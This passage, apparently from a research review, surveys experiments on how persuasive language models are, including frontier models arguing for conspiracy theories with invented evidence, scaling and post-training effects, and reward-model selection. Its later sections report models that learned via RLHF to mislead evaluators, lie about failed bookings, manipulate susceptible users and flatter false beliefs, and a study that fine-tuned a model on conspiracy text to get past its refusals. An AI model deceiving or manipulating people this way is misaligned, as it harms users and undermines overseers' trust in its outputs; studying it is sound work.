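Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory were all then told that the model might have used false information, and they talked to a second model that rebutted the first model's false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second study went from 49% to 99% confidence that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour, and then to 10% after the correction.

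The beliefs were evidently easy to correct, at least within the hour. But few people outside an experiment will get an immediate correction from a model given the whole conversation. A correction that comes weeks later from a source the person doesn't trust could easily work less well.

#### Four frontier models

The fourth study, with 1,272 people, compared four frontier models that had their normal safeguards in place. All four were told to argue for the theory and were allowed to invent evidence.

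| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims when told to argue for it | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in only 15.6% of conversations. In 62.5% it ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, which is why belief fell. It argued for the theory in about one conversation in five, so its safeguard was strong but incomplete. The average change in belief of −14.0 points covers all of its conversations, so it doesn't show how persuasive GPT-5.2 would be if it complied.

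Among the three models that usually complied, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but there is no sign that a model needs to make more false claims to be more misleading.

Participants in this study also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a model argued for it, that share rose by at most 8.8 points, which could be due to chance. People seem more cautious about repeating a conspiracy theory than about privately finding it plausible. If real posts follow the same pattern, this caution would slow the spread of false beliefs.

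### Whether the truth has an advantage

One argument is that false persuasion limits itself, because true claims have more evidence behind them and people defending falsehoods are more likely to contradict themselves. People who hear both sides should therefore drift towards the truth. The opposing argument is that nobody can check a stream of facts during a conversation, and that a liar can invent whatever would be most convincing. The results look contradictory at first.

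| Study and model | Starting point | Arguing for the truth | Arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% correct without help | accuracy up 12.2 points | accuracy down 15.1 points |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 | 75% correct without help | accuracy up 8.3 points | accuracy down 17.5 points |
| Costello and colleagues, ordinary GPT-4o | unsure | belief moved 12.9 points | belief moved 11.9 points |
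| Jones and colleagues, Experiment 1, GPT-4.5 | 21% confident | 76% persuaded | 82% persuaded |
| Jones and colleagues, Experiment 4, GPT-5 | 90% confident | 78% persuaded | 63% persuaded |

Claude turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, at least partly because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people already had about 70 answers in 100 right. Claude corrected 41% of the wrong answers (12.2 of 29.8) and turned 22% of the right ones wrong (15.1 of 70.2), so by this measure true claims were more persuasive. However, many of the people who were wrong may have been guessing, which would have made them easier to persuade in any case, so the quiz can't show whether true or false claims are more persuasive.

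Jones and colleagues come closest to settling whether models persuade people of true claims more often than false ones. They pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant and its earlier record couldn't distort the comparison. Models succeeded 81% of the time when they argued for the truth and 71% when they argued for a falsehood. The gap grew with participants' confidence, from about one percentage point among those who were 50% sure of their answer to about 17 points among those who were 90% sure.

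Confident people were harder to persuade mainly when they were right. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance of talking someone out of a correct answer fell from 82% to 60%, while the chance of talking someone out of an incorrect answer fell only from 83% to 77%. Confidence alone therefore can't explain their resistance. A plausible explanation is that people who are right often know something about the subject, which helps them spot a bad argument.

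This also explains most of the apparent conflict with the results of Costello and colleagues, who recruited only people who were unsure. In the pooled data, such people are about as easy to mislead as to correct, so one would expect the average effect to be equal in both directions. Even in that group, large changes were more common toward the truth. In the first conspiracy study, 16% moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

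The advantage offers limited protection. Participants in the Jones experiments were at least 90% sure of only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, where the advantage almost disappears.

Better persuaders may also depend less on the truth. In Experiment 4, 123 people discussed the final question with another participant instead of GPT-5. The human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. This gap was wider than GPT-5's, though the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded that its assigned answer was wrong, almost always when it was defending a falsehood. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. The GPT-5 experiment left out the questions that had produced the most concessions, but on the remaining questions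 GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it defended a falsehood.

It is also unclear whether correct answers had the advantage because they were true. The correct answer was nearly always the one the model would have given if asked directly, and a model may argue better for its default answer. If so, the advantage would offer people no protection when that default answer was false.

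### Whether models can stand in for people

Experiments on people are slow and sometimes unethical, so researchers could instead have a second model play the person and record whether it changes its mind. The simulation would have to be much more realistic than in APE, because the model has to change its mind when a real person would.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested whether models are persuaded by the same replies as people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, in which one reply had changed the poster's view and the other hadn't. Eight models then played the poster and judged every reply. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance,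 ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5, only slightly above chance.

Exactly half of these replies had succeeded, but GLM-4.7's judgments imply a success rate of about 33%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's imply about 80%. A laboratory could more than double its measured success rate just by changing the model that plays the person. Using several models wouldn't necessarily help, because they agreed with one another much more than with people. Some of the disagreement may come from the data, since a poster who didn't mark a reply might never have read it. That can't explain why the models' success rates differ so much.

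Simulations do better when they start from a real person's opinion. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in Britain read Reddit comments on topics such as universal basic income and recorded their opinions before and after. Six models then simulated each person using their starting opinion, demographic details and personality scores. Five of the six showed no clear overall bias. When the models also had to guess the starting opinions, all six failed.

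Even with the right starting point, the models changed their opinions more often than people did, and by smaller amounts. A simulation could therefore estimate the average change fairly accurately but miscount how many people changed their minds. The models also couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing, which is close to the main thing a test of persuasion must measure. Newer or more capable models were not reliably better at the task. Gemini 3 Flash, a lightweight model, was at least as accurate as Claude Opus 4.6 and clearly more accurate than GPT-5.2.

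Models can also be the targets of persuasion. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open-weight models answer 2,500 questions with known answers, showed them the answers of six invented peers, and asked again. The models abandoned right answers 15.6% of the time when the peers were divided, and 62.9% of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer. When all six gave the right answer, the rate at which models fixed their own mistakes rose from 32.7% to 51.5%, a much smaller increase.

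If these models were used as substitutes for people, the results would suggest that false claims are more persuasive than true ones, the reverse of what Jones and colleagues found among confident people. But the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, and the peers gave no reasons for their answers, so the test measured conformity more than response to argument. Models also varied widely. When their peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, Gemma 2 9B abandoned 18% of its right answers and Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 96%, so no single rate of model gullibility could stand in for a human one.

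Another shortcut is to have a model read the transcript of a conversation with a real person and estimate how much that person's beliefs changed. Existing manipulation detectors do this badly. Most of their scores were unrelated to the belief shifts that Shen and colleagues measured.

Asking directly about belief worked better. Shen and colleagues gave four models each transcript and the person's initial rating, and had them predict the final rating. The predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. At best, the predictions accounted for about a fifth of the variation between people, and the most accurate model missed by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale. Adding details of the person's background and personality hardly improved the predictions.

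The errors partly cancelled out over many conversations. Llama 3.1 70B overestimated the average shift by less than 3 points, and GPT-4o underestimated it by just over 1. Such predictions might therefore give a rough estimate of an average effect, but not a count of the people a model misled. GPT-4o was the chatbot in every conversation, so it is unknown whether the predictions would rank different persuaders correctly.

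Detecting manipulation can still help the person in the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment in which an interface pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics while people were talking to it. The beliefs of people who saw these warnings moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's hidden aim, compared with 15.3 points for people who saw none. This is compatible with the weak correlations that Shen and colleagues found, because a warning may make people distrust the whole conversation even if the tactic it points out would have had little effect on them.

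## The effects of model size and of persuasion training

When one chatbot persuades more people than another, the cause could be its size or its training, because finished models usually differ in both. Researchers can separate the two by giving models of many sizes the same training, or by training one model in several ways. The largest such experiments concern political opinions and come from overlapping teams led by Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford University and later also at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

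### Single messages

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write messages of 150 to 250 words on each of ten American policy issues. The models included the frontier models of the time, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Almost 26,000 American adults each gave their opinion on one issue, some after reading a model's message and some after reading one written by a human researcher. The control group read nothing.

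A model of average size in the sample, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. The effect grew with the logarithm of a model's size:

increase in persuasive effect = 1.26 × ln(new size ÷ old size)

Each doubling of the parameter count therefore adds about 0.9 points (1.26 × 0.69). Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters adds as much as going from 350 to 700 billion, though the second increase takes fifty times as many extra parameters.

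Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that frontier models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. That seems too strong, because by their own formula a tenfold increase in size adds 2.9 points, half the average model's effect. The conclusion fits their direct comparisons better. Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, was not detectably less persuasive than either frontier model, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

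Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for what the larger models did better. They scored messages out of 3 for whether they were legible, kept to the topic and argued for the assigned side. This score predicted persuasion, while message length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not reliably do so. Models that averaged 2 or less were not persuasive, and once the analysis controlled for the score, size no longer predicted persuasion. The small models may have been less persuasive mainly because they often failed to write a coherent argument for the right position. The frontier models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected even larger models to be little more persuasive. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and it covers only single messages from models that had not been trained to persuade.

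### Conversations with 19 models

Conversation gives a model more room to improve, because it can answer objections and keep adding arguments. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three studies of 19 models and 707 political positions. The studies involved 42,357 people, some of whom are counted more than once in the total of 76,977 participants.

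The participants were British adults recruited online. Each rated a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. GPT-4o moved opinion by about 6 points with a 200-word message and about 9 points in conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversational effect remained.

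These percentage points don't measure harm. Someone who comes to favour higher taxes has changed their mind on a question that well-informed people dispute, and their rating of the policy can't show whether the model manipulated them, gave them a false belief or led them to act against their own interests. The studies are still relevant to harm because a change that makes a model better at arguing about taxes may also make it better at arguing for a bad investment, though they didn't test this.

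### Model size with the same training

A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but is poor at holding a conversation. Developers correct this with chat tuning, and each uses its own examples and methods. If the developers with the largest models also tune them best, a chart of persuasion against size will show the effect of better tuning as if it were an effect of size.

Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by giving open-weight models of very different sizes the same chat tuning, on 100,000 general conversations from the public dataset UltraChat. If a larger model then persuades more people, better tuning can't be the reason. The table shows some of the results from the first study.

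| Model, all with the same chat tuning | Pretraining compute (10²¹ operations) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 168 | 5.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 720 | 5.2 |
| Qwen1.5, 32 billion | 768 | 7.4 |
| Qwen1.5, 72 billion | 1,296 | 6.3 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 6,300 | 8.0 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 36,450 | 8.7 |

Across all the identically tuned models, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute was associated with 1.83 more points of persuasion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). This is good evidence that larger models are more persuasive when their post-training is the same. The 2024 slope is based on parameters instead of compute, and on data from a different country and about different issues, so comparing the two slopes can't show whether size matters more in conversation than in single messages.

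The models received identical tuning but differ in more than size. The Llama and Qwen models learned from different text in pretraining. The 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen used nearly the same compute, yet their effects differed by 2.1 points.

Each increase in model size may also add less persuasion than the last. Between the two largest Llama models, compute rose almost sixfold but persuasion rose by only 0.75 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A flexible curve fitted the identically tuned models slightly better than a straight line, but not by enough for Hackenburg and colleagues to prefer it.

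Among models with their developers' own tuning, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the slope was only 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. It is therefore unclear from these models alone whether larger models are more persuasive. A direct comparison found a shallower slope among these models than among the identically tuned ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Grok 3 used about twelve times as much compute as GPT-4o, but Grok 3's persuasive effect was 9.1 points, compared with 8.6 for one version of GPT-4o and 11.8 for another.

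Some of the uncertainty is about model size itself, because the study's materials contain two estimates of GPT-4o's compute, one four times the other.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The two are probably the same size, and Hackenburg and colleagues treat post-training as the only difference between them, so this comparison gives the clearest sign of how much a developer's post-training can matter.

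Hackenburg and colleagues compare this gap with the gains their fitted line predicts for models larger than any they tested. Ten times the compute of a frontier model would add 1.59 points and a hundred times would add 3.19, so they conclude that the change in post-training had a larger effect than a hundredfold increase in compute would have.

The comparison with a hundredfold increase in compute depends on which figures are used. The 3.50-point gap includes conversations in which the experimenters had added their own persuasion training to both versions. Without those, the gap is 3.15 points, almost exactly what the line predicts for a hundredfold increase. But the line is fitted to both identically tuned and commercial models. The identically tuned models alone give a steeper slope, which predicts 3.66 points, more than either figure for the gap. A safer conclusion is that the newer post-training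 raised persuasion by clearly more than a tenfold increase in compute would, and perhaps by as much as a hundredfold one.

Results from Qwen1.5-72B, an open-weight model of known size, support the same conclusion. The first study tested two versions with the same pretraining, one with the experimenters' basic chat tuning and one with the developer's own tuning. The basic version moved opinion by 6.3 points and the developer's version by 8.7. The 2.4-point difference is larger than the fitted line predicts for ten times the compute.

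Neither comparison shows which part of post-training caused the difference in persuasiveness. But the newer GPT-4o made about three times as many checkable factual claims per conversation as the older one, and making many such claims was common among the more persuasive models.

### Selecting the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They first used supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study.

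The experimenters then used a reward model to choose among finished replies instead of training the persuading model. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a conversation would turn out to be from what had been said so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

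The second study tested both methods, separately and together, on the smallest and largest Llama models.

| Version | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Llama, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chat tuning | 5.9 points | 7.6 points |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 6.7 points | 7.8 points |
| With reward-model selection | 9.0 points | 9.8 points |
| With both | 9.1 points | 9.9 points |

Selecting the best of a dozen replies raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, a gain of just over 50%. The large model used about fifty times as much pretraining compute, but with basic tuning it was only 1.7 points more persuasive than the small one, so selection helped the small model more than the extra compute would have. Selection also brought the small model level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 points in the same study. Fine-tuning produced an average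 gain of 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use such methods to build strong persuaders and avoid the safeguards on the largest commercial models. The warning is reasonable, but the small model in this experiment had to write a dozen replies for every one it sent, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o chose between them. It is not yet known whether a small reward model could choose as well.

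Selection had a much smaller effect on commercial models, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a heavily tuned model writes more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variety to choose from. They also think their method understates what selection could do, because all the candidate replies at each turn followed the same persuasion strategy.

### More claims and lower accuracy

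The instructions given to a model also affected how persuasive it was. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, adding 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, made it less persuasive than the simple instruction. Giving the model information about the person, such as their age, politics or reasons for their opinion, added only 0.4 points on average.

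Across the prompts, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions in the three studies. A model judge that measures manipulation by looking for guilt trips and false urgency could therefore find nothing in a transcript that persuades with one statistic after another.

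Some of those statistics were false. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but the share varied considerably with the model's size, training and instructions.

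| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, same chat tuning | +1.8 | +5.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning of Llama | no clear change | +4.9 |
| Reward-model selection with Llama | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.2 | −12.5 |
| Facts-and-evidence prompt for the March 2025 GPT-4o, compared with other prompts | +3.5 | −16.2 |

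Model size is an exception to the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. Larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate, at least among models with the same tuning. The smallest Qwen model got only 40% of its claims right, and the largest Llama got 74%. Accuracy fell when the gain in persuasion came from reward-model selection, the newer version of GPT-4o or the prompt.

Larger commercial models were not always more accurate. In the second study, GPT-4.5's claims were accurate 70% of the time, about the same as those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 83% for the much older GPT-3.5. The ratings are only comparable within a study, since the same version of GPT-4o scored 80% in the second study and 89% in the third.

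The share of accurate claims understates the increase in inaccurate claims people heard, because the persuasive versions also made more claims overall. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were inaccurate gives a rough count per conversation. With ordinary prompts, the August 2024 GPT-4o made about 0.3 inaccurate claims per conversation and the March 2025 version made about 2. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March 2025 version made between 10 and 11.

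Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the most effective model, prompt and training. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, and looked at how far opinion had moved in them. The average effect was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

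### Whether the false claims did the persuading

A model might persuade more people because it makes false claims, which can be more striking than the truth. Or it might simply make more claims, which persuade people whether or not they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues think the false claims were mostly a by-product of making more claims, for two reasons.

When the 405-billion-parameter Llama was told to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt, but it was no more persuasive and, if anything, slightly less. This is a weak test, because such a small increase in false claims would hardly affect persuasion even if falsehoods were much more persuasive than facts.

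Their other reason is that, across all the conditions in the three studies, those with more false claims were no more persuasive once the total number of claims was taken into account. In the third study, one more accurate claim per conversation was associated with 0.31 more points of persuasion, and one more false claim with only 0.01 more (0.31 − 0.30). This evidence is stronger, but the conditions also differed in model and prompt, so it doesn't show the effect of replacing a true claim with a false one in the same conversation.

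AISI's summary of the research, *How do AI models persuade?*, offers the plausible explanation that a model pushed to produce more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material. This would explain why accuracy fell most with the prompt that asked for facts and evidence.

The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that this doesn't hold for every subject, because an instruction to be accurate made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. The results are compatible if the supply of true arguments matters. Inventing evidence adds little in a dispute about taxes, where both sides can cite plenty of real evidence, but it helps more with a false conspiracy theory, which has much less real evidence behind it.

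False claims can also do harm without changing anyone's opinion of a policy. Someone may leave a conversation about hospital funding with the same opinion as before but believing a made-up statistic about waiting times, which they later repeat. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how often models made false claims, but their results don't show how often people came to believe them, because the study measured opinions on policies rather than belief in individual claims.

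### Conflicting results on fine-tuning

A smaller study from October 2026 found that supervised fine-tuning did help. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama in three stages and tested it after each one. They started with a version that another developer had modified to refuse much less. It still refused requests to write more persuasively, so they fine-tuned it on text from conspiracy websites, which made it comply.

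The next stage was supervised fine-tuning on persuasive arguments that Anthropic had collected for a 2024 study. The last was preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies instead of single examples. Each pair contained two arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed people's minds more. This stage trained the model to favour the more persuasive argument by a set margin more than it had before.

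The experiment had 835 American participants in five groups. Each person read a text on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state, and rated their agreement before and after. One group read neutral texts, three read texts from the successive versions of the Llama model, and one read texts from GPT-4. All the models' texts were personalised.

The conspiracy-trained model raised agreement by an average of 0.10 on the study's scale, and by 0.18 after fine-tuning on arguments. This gain of 0.30 standard deviations was modest but statistically significant. Preference optimisation brought the average to 0.19, a further gain of 0.03 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance. Dalmiere and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove preference optimisation is useless, since they didn't test whether the two versions were equivalent.

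The results on fine-tuning most likely differ because the studies started with different models. Hackenburg and colleagues began with ordinary chat-tuned models that already moved opinion by about 6 to 8 points. Dalmiere and colleagues began with a model whose latest training had taught it to write like a conspiracy website. Teaching it to write a normal argument may have restored some of the persuasiveness it had lost, much as the larger models of 2024 gained from being coherent and staying on topic. If so, the gain is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning would improve a model that can already argue competently.

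The tasks also differed. Dalmiere and colleagues trained the model on written arguments and had it write arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on whole conversations, whose success probably depended partly on the participant. Some conversations may have succeeded because the person was easy to persuade, and a model learns nothing useful from imitating its side of those. The reward model could draw on both successful and unsuccessful conversations, and it compared a dozen replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation, which may be why it worked when imitation didn't.

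That makes the failure of preference optimisation more surprising, since it also learns from comparisons. But its training pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the fine-tuning data, so the model may have had little left to learn. Dalmiere and colleagues also chose their training settings by having a model judge the output's coherence, not its persuasiveness. Better settings or new data might have given a different result.

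The study's result for GPT-4 is another reason for caution. GPT-4's texts moved opinion no more than the neutral ones, even though they were personalised and the model was instructed to persuade, whereas GPT-4 Turbo was among the most persuasive models in the 2024 experiment with single messages. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their study, and the groups that show the benefit of fine-tuning contained only 339 people, compared with more than 19,000 conversations in the corresponding test by Hackenburg and colleagues. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not compare an ordinary chat-tuned Llama with the same model after fine-tuning on the arguments, the comparison that would best settle the disagreement.

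## Persuasive errors caused by training for approval, warmth or sales

A model can become misleadingly persuasive even if nobody trains it to persuade. Its developers may only want replies that people rate highly, a friendlier tone or product descriptions that sell. Four sets of experiments trained models for goals like these and compared each model before and after this training, so differences in pretraining can't explain the changes.

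### Rewarding what looks right

Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards replies that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. The problem develops in steps:

1. A rater with little time, or a reward model that imitates such raters, scores each reply by how good it looks.
2. A wrong reply with an obvious mistake scores badly, but a wrong reply with a confident tone and an invented statistic may score as well as a right one.
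3. Training therefore makes confident tones and invented statistics more common.
4. The cycle repeats, and the model's remaining mistakes become harder to spot.

Nobody has to want a deceptive model for this to happen. The approval a model receives is:

**approval = (share right × approval of right answers) + (share wrong × approval of wrong answers)**

In an invented example, a model gets half its answers right, and raters approve of 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so its overall approval is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%. If the model learns enough to get 60% of its answers right, approval rises to 64%. If it learns no new facts but makes its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve of 60% of them, approval rises to 70%. Training that measures only approval would favour the second change. If raters caught every mistake, the model could gain approval only by being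 right more often or by explaining its right answers better.

### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this mechanism on people. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew how to program had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

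Training raised the evaluators' approval but barely changed how often the models were right. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgments of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
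| Reading, people's preferences between chatbot replies | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and included more believable fabricated evidence. The programming model's code became more tangled, and it often passed the evaluators' tests but failed more thorough ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

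Later work has weakened the study considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it couldn't assess whether an answer was correct. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

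Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with the full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1 8B) and a prompt that had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model and prompt, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing information, but this test suggests that other causes contributed too.

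Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is a reasonable defence of limiting what the reward model could see, but a weaker defence of hiding the passage from the model that had to answer the question, since no developer would do that on purpose.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining mistakes were more convincing. Even if they were, it might have misled people less often overall. Suppose evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%. The share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would have fallen from 24% to 20%:

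before: 0.51 × 0.467 = 0.24

after: 0.28 × 0.702 = 0.20.

The programming result is more reliable, but it is still uncertain because the code cut off about a third of the task descriptions and Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment. None of this work compares models of different sizes.

### Users whose approval is easy to win

Unlike most paid evaluators, users rate replies to their own messages, which often reveal what they want to hear. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, to agree with extreme political views and to encourage people who were tempted to take drugs.

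In another experiment, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when the susceptible users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

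Two remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples had little effect on the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which stopped the model from lying about bookings. But the model then learned to manipulate users in a way that is harder to detect. It talked them out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

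These results come only from simulated users. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic, because the simulated users who followed harmful advice then had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly. They argue that this matters less than it seems, since a model needs only a few susceptible people to learn from. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the experiment also made those people easy to recognise and consistent in their ratings, and real feedback is much noisier.

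The same behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest (27 billion parameters), so greater size did not prevent it, at least in that range.

### Warmth and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It can count as persuasion under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, which includes strengthening a belief the user already holds. A chatbot that tells someone they are right to think a false remedy works can make them more confident in it and more likely to act on it. Experiments that count how many people switch from a right answer to a wrong one miss this harm, because the user was already wrong.

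Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to be friendlier. The training data came from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations whose replies GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer style. GPT-4o was told to leave the facts unchanged and, according to the study's 2025 preprint, to reassure users and validate their feelings.

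The warmer models made more mistakes than the original models on questions with known answers, by 7.4 percentage points on average and 8.6 on medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) describes a hoax that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models correctly dismiss it, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

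The test had no human users, so it measured how often the models gave wrong answers but not how many people would believe those answers. In 1,000 medical conversations like those in the test, the warm models would give about 86 more wrong answers.

All five models became less accurate, so the problem affects larger ones too. The smallest, Llama 8B, was the only one that also did worse on a test of general knowledge, which suggests that small models may be easier to damage by fine-tuning. But the five models differ in much more than size, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of size.

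#### Whether warmth is to blame

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These versions ranged from 3 points less accurate than the original models to 13 points more accurate. The researchers concluded that warmth probably caused the mistakes.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes part of this conclusion. Based on its own controls trained on the same data, it attributes much of the damage to the unfamiliar training text and less to the warm rewriting. The conversations came from ShareGPT, the collection of ChatGPT transcripts that Ibrahim and colleagues also used.

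The two results may be compatible. Rewriting replies in a cold style removes padding as well as warmth, and removing the padding could have offset some of the damage from the training text. If so, comparing warm models with cold ones exaggerates the effect of warmth. In the newer study, though, models trained with reinforcement learning to be more empathetic still recalled facts less well and became less honest about their beliefs. The effects of warmth training also varied between tasks, models and training methods, so the 7.4-point average is unlikely to apply in general.

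### Sales, votes and likes

Companies have a reason to train models on what sells. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of such training on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, and 20 simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches, and did the same with campaign statements and social media posts. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the facts provided.

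The table shows results for the versions that also learned to predict the simulated audience's comments. GPT-4o labelled the texts.

| Share of texts with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
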